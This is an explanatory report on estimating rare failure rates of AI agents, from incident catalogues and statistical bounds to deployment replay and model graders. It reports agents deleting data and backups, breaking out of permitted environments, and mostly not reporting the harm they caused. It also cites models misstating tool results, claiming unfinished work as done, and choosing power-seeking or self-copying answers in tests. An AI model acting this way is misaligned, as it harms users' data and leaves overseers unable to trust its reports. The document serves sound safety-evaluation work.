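| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, 184 with real harm | 92 records, 87 of them with real harm |

The figures can't be added up, because the same event may appear in both collections. Replit does.

Both collections show agents doing serious damage without an attacker, but such cases make up 86 percent of the harm in the first and 47 percent in the second. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they count. The first catalogue counts attack campaigns separately from its 72 incidents, while Kumar and colleagues include them, along with attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output.

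Data loss is the most common harm, accounting for 32 of the 72 real-use incidents in the first catalogue. Data disclosure and agents breaking out of their permitted environment follow, with ten each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines file damage in 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits. Agents overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44 percent of cases and deleted them in 39 percent. Overwriting is harder to notice than deletion because the file name remains.

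The agents usually didn't notice either. In 68 percent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 21 percent it recognised the harm and apologised. Operators therefore can't rely on agents to report their own failures. Two exceptions are the PocketOS agent, which admitted its error when asked, and the Claude Code agent that reportedly told its user "I broke something".

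New incidents may still fit familiar categories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) builds a taxonomy from 695 incidents in two public databases whose entries link to media reports. A check on 23 incidents found no failure that needed a new category. The 14 classes that hold a single incident each don't necessarily contradict this, because the number of rare types depends on how finely failures are divided. The same incident could be described as "the agent acted on the wrong target", which is a common failure, or as "the agent followed a Windows junction out of a test copy", which may have happened only once.

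Collections also help find gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker. An agent could pass all of them and still do what the PocketOS agent did. An operator can turn the recorded cases into test scenarios, for example by leaving a powerful token unrelated to the agent's task where the agent will find it, then making a login fail.

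### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the security company Cyera, gives the largest of these counts of damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for protecting company data, including a product named Agent Guardian, so it benefits from a high count. Its researchers collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and community threads. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results. They kept 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

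The count is not fully reliable. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. Elsewhere the study describes the 188 as cases that involved production environments, which is a different criterion. Some entries don't fit the usual meaning of an agent's action, such as a publicly accessible database behind a customer-service chatbot. Three cases of agents stuck in a loop are listed separately but all ended in a $47,000 bill, which may be a coincidence or the same incident counted three times. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their 602 candidates, so repeated reports are a real problem.

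Collections of incidents also contain outdated facts. A month after Crane had announced the recovery, the study still said that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also records significant data loss. The first version of a story gets the most attention, and a collector who works from press reports may never see the correction.

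Cyera's list is still useful for finding types of failure. Its largest group, 65 cases of deleted data and destroyed code, is consistent with the other collections. The list also includes damage that lists of deletions miss. Some agents ran up charges in endless loops, and others passed off invented records as real data, so later queries returned wrong results without warning.

### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

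A list of incidents contains only some of the failures and no count of the opportunities. Write *N* for the number of calls that agents make, *p* for the share that do harm, and *d* for the chance that a harmful call ends up on the list. The expected number of entries is

*N* × *p* × *d*.

Suppose one product makes a billion calls a year and one in 100,000 does harm, while another makes ten million and one in 1,000 does harm. Each causes 10,000 harmful calls. If one in 1,000 of those becomes public, each product has ten public incidents, although the second product's rate of harm per call is a hundred times higher.

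Trends in case counts have the same problem. Cyera counted 27 cases from January to November 2025 and found a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which means a larger *N*. More press interest would also increase the count, by raising *d*. The failure rate per call could have fallen even as the count rose.

Even shares within a list can mislead. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 54 percent of the records on fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8 percent for systems that need a person's approval. This gap doesn't show that approval prevents most harm, because nearly all the records in the second group are vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, which rarely hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the overall share with real harm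 rose from 24 to 40 percent. They warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, and compare it with NASA's collection of voluntary reports on aviation safety, which has the same limit.

Severe failures are much more likely to become public than mild ones, which turns the distribution of severity upside down. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover. Suppose the true share were 1 percent, as in the example service. An irreversible failure would then need to be only 66 times as likely to be published as a reversible one for the list to show 40 percent:

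(0.01 × 66) / (0.01 × 66 + 0.99) = 0.40.

A ratio of 66 is plausible because a company that loses its database may have to explain the outage to customers, while one that reverses a wrong refund has no reason to tell anyone.

Over-broad reads seldom lead to a complaint, so their *d* is close to zero. Halamish and Tokarev likewise expect exposed secrets and excessive permissions to be heavily under-reported, because companies may fix them quietly or never notice them. So finding few such cases in a collection is not evidence that they are rare.

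### Figures with a denominator

Operators know how many calls their agents make, so they can publish the rates that the collections lack. Anthropic, for example, reported that 0.8 percent of its sampled tool calls were irreversible actions. At that rate, the example service would take about 8,000 irreversible actions a day. On average, one harmful irreversible action would occur every ten days, or about one in 80,000. If an operator treated every irreversible action as an incident, nearly all of them would be false alarms.

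The sample gives the number of opportunities for irreversible harm but not the number of failures. Anthropic reports what share of users have rules that let shell commands run without approval. It doesn't report the share of calls those rules cover, so its figure can't show how often a person could have stopped a bad call. Combining the two figures would not give a rate of harm.

To publish a failure rate for a deployed agent, an operator would have to count failures and tool calls over the same period and separate the failures by severity. It would also have to explain how it looked for failures, because a count of complaints would miss almost all over-broad reads.

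## Estimating a rare failure rate before release

Before release, an operator has no live traffic to count, so it must estimate the failure rate from tests. Ordinary tests are far too small to measure a rare failure rate. Red Hat suggests sending each test query to the agent eight times and passing it if, for example, 85 percent of the runs choose the right tool. An agent that chooses the wrong tool in one run of eight would pass. Such a test can catch the kind of fault it is meant for, such as an update that makes the agent search the web whenever a user writes "Hello". But an agent that fails 30 percent of the time still has a 6 percent chance of completing all eight runs without an error.

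### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent makes *n* calls in a test and none of them does harm. If the calls are independent and each does harm with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

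*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean calls, the upper bound is one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the example service's rate of harmful calls. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean calls, or about seven hours of the service's traffic. Bounding irreversible failures at one per 10 million calls takes 30 million clean calls, or a month of traffic.

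A confidence of 95 percent means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that this agent's rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what the operator knew about the agent beforehand.

An agent that barely meets the target will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, it makes three harmful calls in 300,000 on average and has a 5 percent chance of making none. An agent with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74 percent chance of making none. An operator therefore needs either an agent much better than the target or a larger test that allows a few failures.

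### When the test finds failures

If a test of *n* calls finds *k* failures, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5 percent chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. With *k* = 0 it reduces to the equation above. Statistical software solves it for other values, and in large tests of rare failures the answer is close to a fixed number divided by *n*:

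| Harmful calls found | Upper 95% bound | Calls needed to support one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 1,696,000 |

The operator has to choose the number of test calls in advance, because an operator who keeps adding calls until the result looks good enough will pass bad agents more than 5 percent of the time.

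A two-sided 95 percent interval also has a lower limit, and each limit leaves out 2.5 percent. For example, ten failures in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1 percent and an interval from 0.048 to 0.18 percent. Higher confidence widens the interval. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found no errors in a million trials on some sets of maths problems. It reported an upper limit of 5.3 in a million instead of 3 because it used two-sided 99 percent intervals.

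Measuring a rate precisely takes many more runs than showing that it is low. Kim and colleagues calculate that it takes about ten million runs to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

### Why 20 calls are not 20 trials

The formulas assume independent trials, but the calls within one task influence each other. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, points out that every step depends on the text from earlier steps, so a single wrong lookup can lead to several harmful calls.

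The 300,000 clean calls come from 15,000 tasks. By the rule of three, 15,000 clean tasks support an upper bound of one affected task in 5,000. That equals one harmful call in 100,000 if each affected task contains one, but five in 100,000 if affected tasks contain five on average. In the second case, the operator would need 75,000 clean tasks, or 1.5 million calls, to support the original target. It is safer to calculate the bound per task and to report separately how many harmful calls an affected task contains.

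Tasks can also resemble each other too closely. If a team generates its 15,000 tasks from 150 templates, it may have tested little more than 150 situations. If it runs them all on one afternoon, it learns almost nothing about a server fault that appears twice a year. If the team changes the model, it has to collect new runs, because the new model may fail at different rates.

### The limits of testing

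Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates such software needs. For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than 300 years.

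Butler and Finelli also rejected the common workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, which engineers can't establish by testing either.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a period without failures reveals about the future. For someone with no other evidence, a system that has run for a certain time without failing has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again. The equivalent for tool calls is easy to calculate. If every value of *p* is equally likely before the test, then after *n* clean calls the chance that the next *N* are also clean is

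(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1).

After 300,000 clean calls, the example service has a 50 percent chance of completing the next 300,000 without harm and a 23 percent chance of completing its first full day without harm. A good record from a similar earlier model would justify more optimism, but the operator would then be relying on that similarity as well as on the test.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because an operator can run thousands of copies at once on simulated tools. If each task cost 50 cents (an invented figure), 300,000 calls would cost $7,500 and 30 million would cost $750,000, excluding the cost of checking which calls were harmful. Plain testing can therefore reach the target for harmful calls, but reaching the target for irreversible ones is too expensive for most operators.

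### Replaying real conversations

A large test is of little use if its tasks don't resemble live traffic. Deployment Simulation, a method introduced in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), avoids invented tasks by reusing real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

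1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write a grader for each kind, fix its instructions, and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

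The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content and false claims about tools. They excluded traffic from businesses, the API and the coding agent Codex, so the main results cover chat responses, not long agent tasks.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven.

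Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. The correlation is high partly because some categories are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

In the researchers' own comparison, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change under their main scoring rule, though it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where rates changed less. An operator can't know in advance which categories will change, so the two methods are best used together. If the simulation's forecast is far from the previous rate, that is a reason to investigate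 before release.

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
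| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results was very accurate, and anyone relying on the previous rate would have missed a threefold increase. The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts.

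To find what caused the largest errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulated rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. Most of the error in the worst forecasts therefore came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which the researchers suspect arose from the software they used to sample responses. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator can run the same check on a current model before trusting a forecast for its successor.

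The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026 and replaced it on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent needs files, databases and web services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the results the tools would have returned.

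They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The original session also let it reproduce temporary faults, which matter because agents often misbehave after an unexpected tool error.

To test realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 percent of cases without the extra information and 49.5 percent with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A continuation can look realistic and still leave out a rare fault, so this doesn't prove that failure rates are the same. More direct evidence came from replaying GPT-5.4's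 sessions with GPT-5.4, which produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

A simulation of this kind has to reproduce what leads to a bad action, such as the credential mismatch in the PocketOS case. The simulated reply to that action doesn't have to be realistic, because an attempt to delete a production database, for example, already counts as a failure.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave more carefully as a result. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1 percent of simulated conversations, 5.4 percent of real ones, and 99 to 100 percent of the cases in traditional evaluations.

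### What a replay can miss

Failure rates can change even when the model stays the same. In the ChatGPT data, a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the model's instructions during the deployment. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations. An operator should also not treat one week's rate as permanent.

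People also use new models in new ways, which old conversations don't contain. The saved conversations include only the old model's earlier steps, so replaying a single response can't show mistakes that build up over a task. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in the researchers' preliminary experiments.

Tests before release still can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues write that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The example service's rate of harmful failures, one in 100,000 calls, is just above that limit, and its rate of irreversible failures is far below it.

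Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic search would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They wanted 95 percent confidence of finding all such behaviours, assuming there were at most ten. With about 700,000 responses, they could reach that confidence only for behaviours more common than 0.00286 percent, or one in 35,000. This threshold is 20/*n*, where *n* is the number of responses, compared with 3/*n* for a failure the grader already checks for.

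An operator without suitable logs can start from public conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That accuracy might be good enough for a chatbot, but WildChat contains little that resembles an agent issuing refunds.

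### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

The aim of extrapolation is to predict failures that were too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability of each input, the chance that one response to it shows the failure. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test input, for example by sampling many responses.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
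3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one input in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

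Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, one in 100 fails at least 0.1 percent of the time, and one in 1,000 fails at least 1 percent of the time. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability at or above | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | −1.93 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | −1.12 | Forecast |
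| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | −0.72 | Forecast |

So the worst input among 100,000 would fail about one time in eight, although no input in the test failed nearly that often.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on unrequested behaviour. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the data. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one.

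Forecasts of how many sets of instructions would produce the bad answer were much rougher, typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make an agent look safer than it is. In the experiments with requests for dangerous substances, the method underestimated the worst input's probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. Since the line depends on only ten inputs, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

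For tool calls, the main obstacle is the first step, measuring each input's failure probability. An input that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost always show no failures in 100 samples, and fitting the line requires ten inputs with measurable probabilities. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the operator can sometimes read the failure probability directly. In the refund example, a single pass through the model would show that "17" has a probability of 1.2 percent, without thousands of replays. That figure covers only one wrong call, and it would change if the model wrote different reasoning before the call.

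The method also assumes that the worst inputs are more extreme versions of the tested inputs. In the version of the example service where the model drops the zero from certain account numbers, all other inputs have an elicitation probability of zero, so no line fitted to their scores could predict the failure.

### Testing more where failures are likely

An operator who knows which situations are risky can test them more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 1 percent of the example service's calls follow a failed lookup and do harm at a rate of 80 per 100,000, while all other calls do harm at a rate of 0.2 per 100,000. The overall rate is then one per 100,000. The operator tests 100,000 calls, half of them after a failed lookup, and gets a typical result:

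| Type of call | Share of traffic | Share of test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a failed lookup | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is the share of traffic divided by the share of the test. Applying it lowers the estimated harmful rate from 40 per 100,000 to 0.8, close to the true value of one. A plain test of 100,000 calls would find one failure on average, and none 37 percent of the time.

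This procedure is called stratified sampling, and the general version is called importance sampling. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an input in real traffic and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* runs is

(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average is correct as long as *Q* gives every input that can fail some chance of being tested.

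The upper bound improves less than the estimate. With no failures in 50,000 calls of other types, the operator can conclude only that their failure rate is below six per 100,000, and so can't claim a smaller upper bound for the whole service. A plain test of 100,000 calls with one failure would give an upper bound of 4.7 per 100,000. Testing risky situations more often measures known risks well but leaves less evidence about unknown ones.

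The gain is largest when the other calls can't cause the failure at all, as with irreversible harm, which only irreversible calls can cause. If irreversible calls are as common as in Anthropic's sample, the example service makes one harmful call per 80,000 irreversible ones, so the operator would need 240,000 clean irreversible calls instead of 30 million clean calls of all types. The operator could collect them by replaying inputs that led to irreversible calls in the past. But this would miss an agent that takes an irreversible step where nobody expected one, as the PocketOS agent did during a routine task.

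Software can also search for the risky inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school maths problems by changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated, and for one model and problem, 82 percent involved the fraction 2/7. Using the cross-entropy method, the researchers started with random variants, then tested the values that occurred in failures more often in the next round. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow interval, but in most cases the reduction was between onefold and fivefold.

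The savings were largest when a question counted as a failure only if most of up to 24 answers to it were wrong, a rule that filters out random slips. An agent that makes each call once would probably benefit less. The search also needs at least one failure to start from, so it might find the account numbers that begin with a zero, but only after a random test had hit one of them.

### Making rare responses more common

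Importance sampling also works on the responses to a single input. Suppose the model writes a wrong customer number once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered copy of the model does so once in ten. A thousand samples from the copy would contain about 100 wrong numbers. Each is weighted by the ratio of the original model's error rate to the copy's, which is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original model would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no wrong numbers.

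Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such copies by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Most of their inputs were harmful requests, but they also measured how often two small models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. The advantage over plain sampling was largest for flattery, the rarer of these behaviours.

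The method requires access to the model's parameters, so customers of commercial providers normally can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason first. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of all the responses together, which could be a serious problem for agents. If the original model is twice as likely as the copy to write each of 20 calls, the combined weight is about a million, and a single sample could dominate the estimate.

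In their experiments, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded a harmful request without changing its meaning. An operator who has precisely measured the failure rate for one refund request therefore can't assume that rate holds for other wordings, and still has to test them.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to estimating even lower probabilities, importance sampling and methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. Both worked better than plain sampling on small models, and importance sampling worked best.

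*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It discusses one of the extrapolation methods that Wu and Hilton introduced. The method splits the model's internal state for each input into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. The estimate can be biased because the parts may not be independent.

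*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates for models that a developer has fine-tuned for a particular purpose. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the token scores until the failure is common enough to measure, then extends a straight line back to the actual model. Like the Gumbel method, it depends on the line staying straight where nobody can check it. None of this work yet provides a tested way to estimate how often an agent will damage something over a 20-call task.

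### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how rare the failure is and what the operator has access to:

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures more common than one in 1,000 | Plain test on several thousand varied tasks | Test tasks may not resemble real ones |
| Failures down to about one in 200,000, with logs of real traffic | Replay with simulated tools | Differences between the simulation and the live system |
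| The same, without logs | Replay of public conversations or realistic invented tasks | Traffic may be very different |
| Many inputs with low but measurable failure rates | Extrapolation from the worst inputs | Misses failures with a separate cause |
| Known risky situations | Extra tests of those situations, with weights | Little evidence about unknown risks |
| Access to the model's weights | Importance sampling from an altered copy | Tested only on single responses |
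| Failures around one in 10 million | No dependable method for agents | |

The operator of the example service has logs, so a replay is the natural choice. Two weeks of traffic contain 700,000 tasks. Replaying one randomly chosen call from each task would avoid linked calls within a task. If the new model's harmful rate is one in 100,000, the replay will contain about seven harmful calls, and that count would give a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 2.1 per 100,000.

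The same replay has a 93 percent chance of containing no irreversible failure. A clean result would show only that such failures are rarer than about one in 230,000 calls. The actual rate could be more than 40 times the target of one in 10 million, so the test can't rule out irreversible harm.

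## Measuring the failure rate in live traffic

Live traffic provides the volume that tests lack, but the calls are unlabelled and harmful ones are rare. The example service makes 30 million calls a month, or about a million a day, of which ten are harmful. To measure the rate, the operator defines the event, chooses a denominator, logs what a reviewer needs, samples the log, labels the sample, corrects for labelling errors and reports the result with an uncertainty interval.

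Every day, Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The problem is the same as with agent failures: violations are rare, people can't read everything, and a model does most of the labelling.

### Defining a harmful call

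A definition works if two people who label the same calls separately reach the same results. For the example service, it could be: a call is harmful if it moved money, changed a record or disclosed data in a way that neither the request nor company policy allowed, and the effect outlasted the task. The last condition excludes a wrong entry that the agent corrects two calls later. The operator also needs rules for unclear cases:

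- If software blocked the call, reviewers record an attempt but no harm.
- If a retry repeats a refund, each extra payment counts as one harmful call.
- If a read brought in unnecessary data that never left the agent, reviewers count it separately as over-broad.

Suppose two people label 200 calls and each marks ten as harmful, with five in common. They agree on 95 percent of all calls, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked. The ten disputed calls show where the definition of "harmful" is unclear.

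Before Pinterest starts using a new measure, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Dobi and colleagues report that unclear rules and changes in the mix of topics often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the variation from either.

### Per call, per task and per customer

Suppose 30,000 customers use the example service on a given day. The same ten harmful calls can produce very different rates:

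| Unit | Number per day | Ten failures, each with a different customer | Ten failures in two tasks of one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Task | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Customer | 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The failure rate per task is the safest measure for comparing two versions of an agent. If a new version makes twice as many calls to do the same work and causes the same harm, its failure rate per call halves. A rate per customer also depends on the period measured. At one failure per 5,000 tasks, a customer who requests 100 tasks a year has about a 2 percent chance of at least one harmful call that year.

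These rates exclude people who were not using the agent. The unfiltered query for recent orders is one call in one task for one customer, but it reads everybody's orders. Pinterest has a similar problem because a single post may reach nobody or many people, so it counts views instead of posts. An operator can likewise report how many customers' records each over-broad read returned.

### What to log, and who may read it

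Reviewers can judge a call only if the log answers these questions:

| Log entry | Question |
|---|---|
| The request and the text the model read | Did anyone ask for this? |
| The tool, the arguments and the model's raw output | Where did a wrong value come from? |
| Permissions held and used | Would a narrower credential have been enough? |
| Rows read and changed, and whose they are | Whose data did the call affect? |
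| The outcome, including later reversals | Did the effect last? |
| Task, customer, time and software versions | Which failures share a cause? |

If the log omits the original request, a reviewer sees only a valid $40 refund to customer 4817 and can't know that customer 4871 had asked for it. The log also needs an entry for each call that times out, or failures during an outage will be missing from the count.

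Such a log is a large collection of personal data. Storing every row that a query returns would create a second copy of the customer database. The operator can instead store row counts, column names and coded customer numbers, and keep full values only for calls in the sample. Pinterest gives its labelling model the content without user identities, restricts access to the samples and deletes them after a set time. But if the operator deletes logs after 30 days, nobody can trace the call behind a wrong refund that a customer reports after two months.

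Privacy rules also limit which traffic a rate describes. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in live ChatGPT traffic using only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and excluded Temporary Chats. They state that their rates best represent this part of the traffic. An operator who is allowed to read 60 percent of conversations should publish the rate for that 60 percent, because the other customers may use the agent differently.

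### A thousand false alarms a day

Since people can't read a million calls a day, a model usually acts as the first grader and flags the calls it considers harmful. Suppose it catches 90 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good ones. One day of the example service then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
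| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If an operator reported the share of flagged calls as the failure rate, the published figure would be about one in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Catching every harmful call would add only one correct flag a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove 500 wrong ones. People at Pinterest therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping the share of violations the model catches above a minimum.

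The same grader would have high precision, the share of flags that are correct, if failures were common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring by language models, reports precision for a base rate of 8 percent, roughly the share of malicious queries in real use. At that rate, nearly 99 percent of the example grader's flags would be correct. An operator can therefore learn little from a published precision without knowing the base rate used to calculate it.

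### Correcting for the grader's errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Write *p* for the true failure rate, *r* for the share of harmful calls that the grader catches and *f* for its false positive rate. The share of calls that it flags is

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

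*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With the exact values from the example, the formula returns one in 100,000. In practice, the operator has to estimate *f*. Suppose people check 10,000 good calls and find that the grader flagged ten of them. The 95 percent interval for *f* then runs from 0.048 to 0.18 percent, and the corrected number of harmful calls depends almost entirely on which value in that range is true:

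| False positive rate | Corrected number of harmful calls per day |
|---|---|
| 0.048% | 588 |
| 0.09% | 121 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.11% | −101 |
| 0.18% | −881 |

A 10% change in *f* moves the estimate by about 111 calls, or 11 times the true number. If the change makes the estimate negative, the operator would report zero, because the number of harmful calls can't be negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model graders and give its variance. For *N* calls in traffic, *G* labelled good calls and *H* labelled harmful ones, it is approximately

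[*m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*G* + *p*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*H*] / (*r* − *f*)².

With 10,000 labelled good calls and 100 labelled harmful ones, the term for *f* is about a hundred times as large as the term for *N* and a million times as large as the term for *r*. The estimate is uncertain by nearly 700 harmful calls a day in either direction. Labelling more good calls reduces only the part that comes from *f*. Reducing that part to five calls would take about 190 million labels, and the same effort would be enough to count the failures directly. Even with that many labels, the term for *N* would leave the estimate uncertain by about 70 calls a day.

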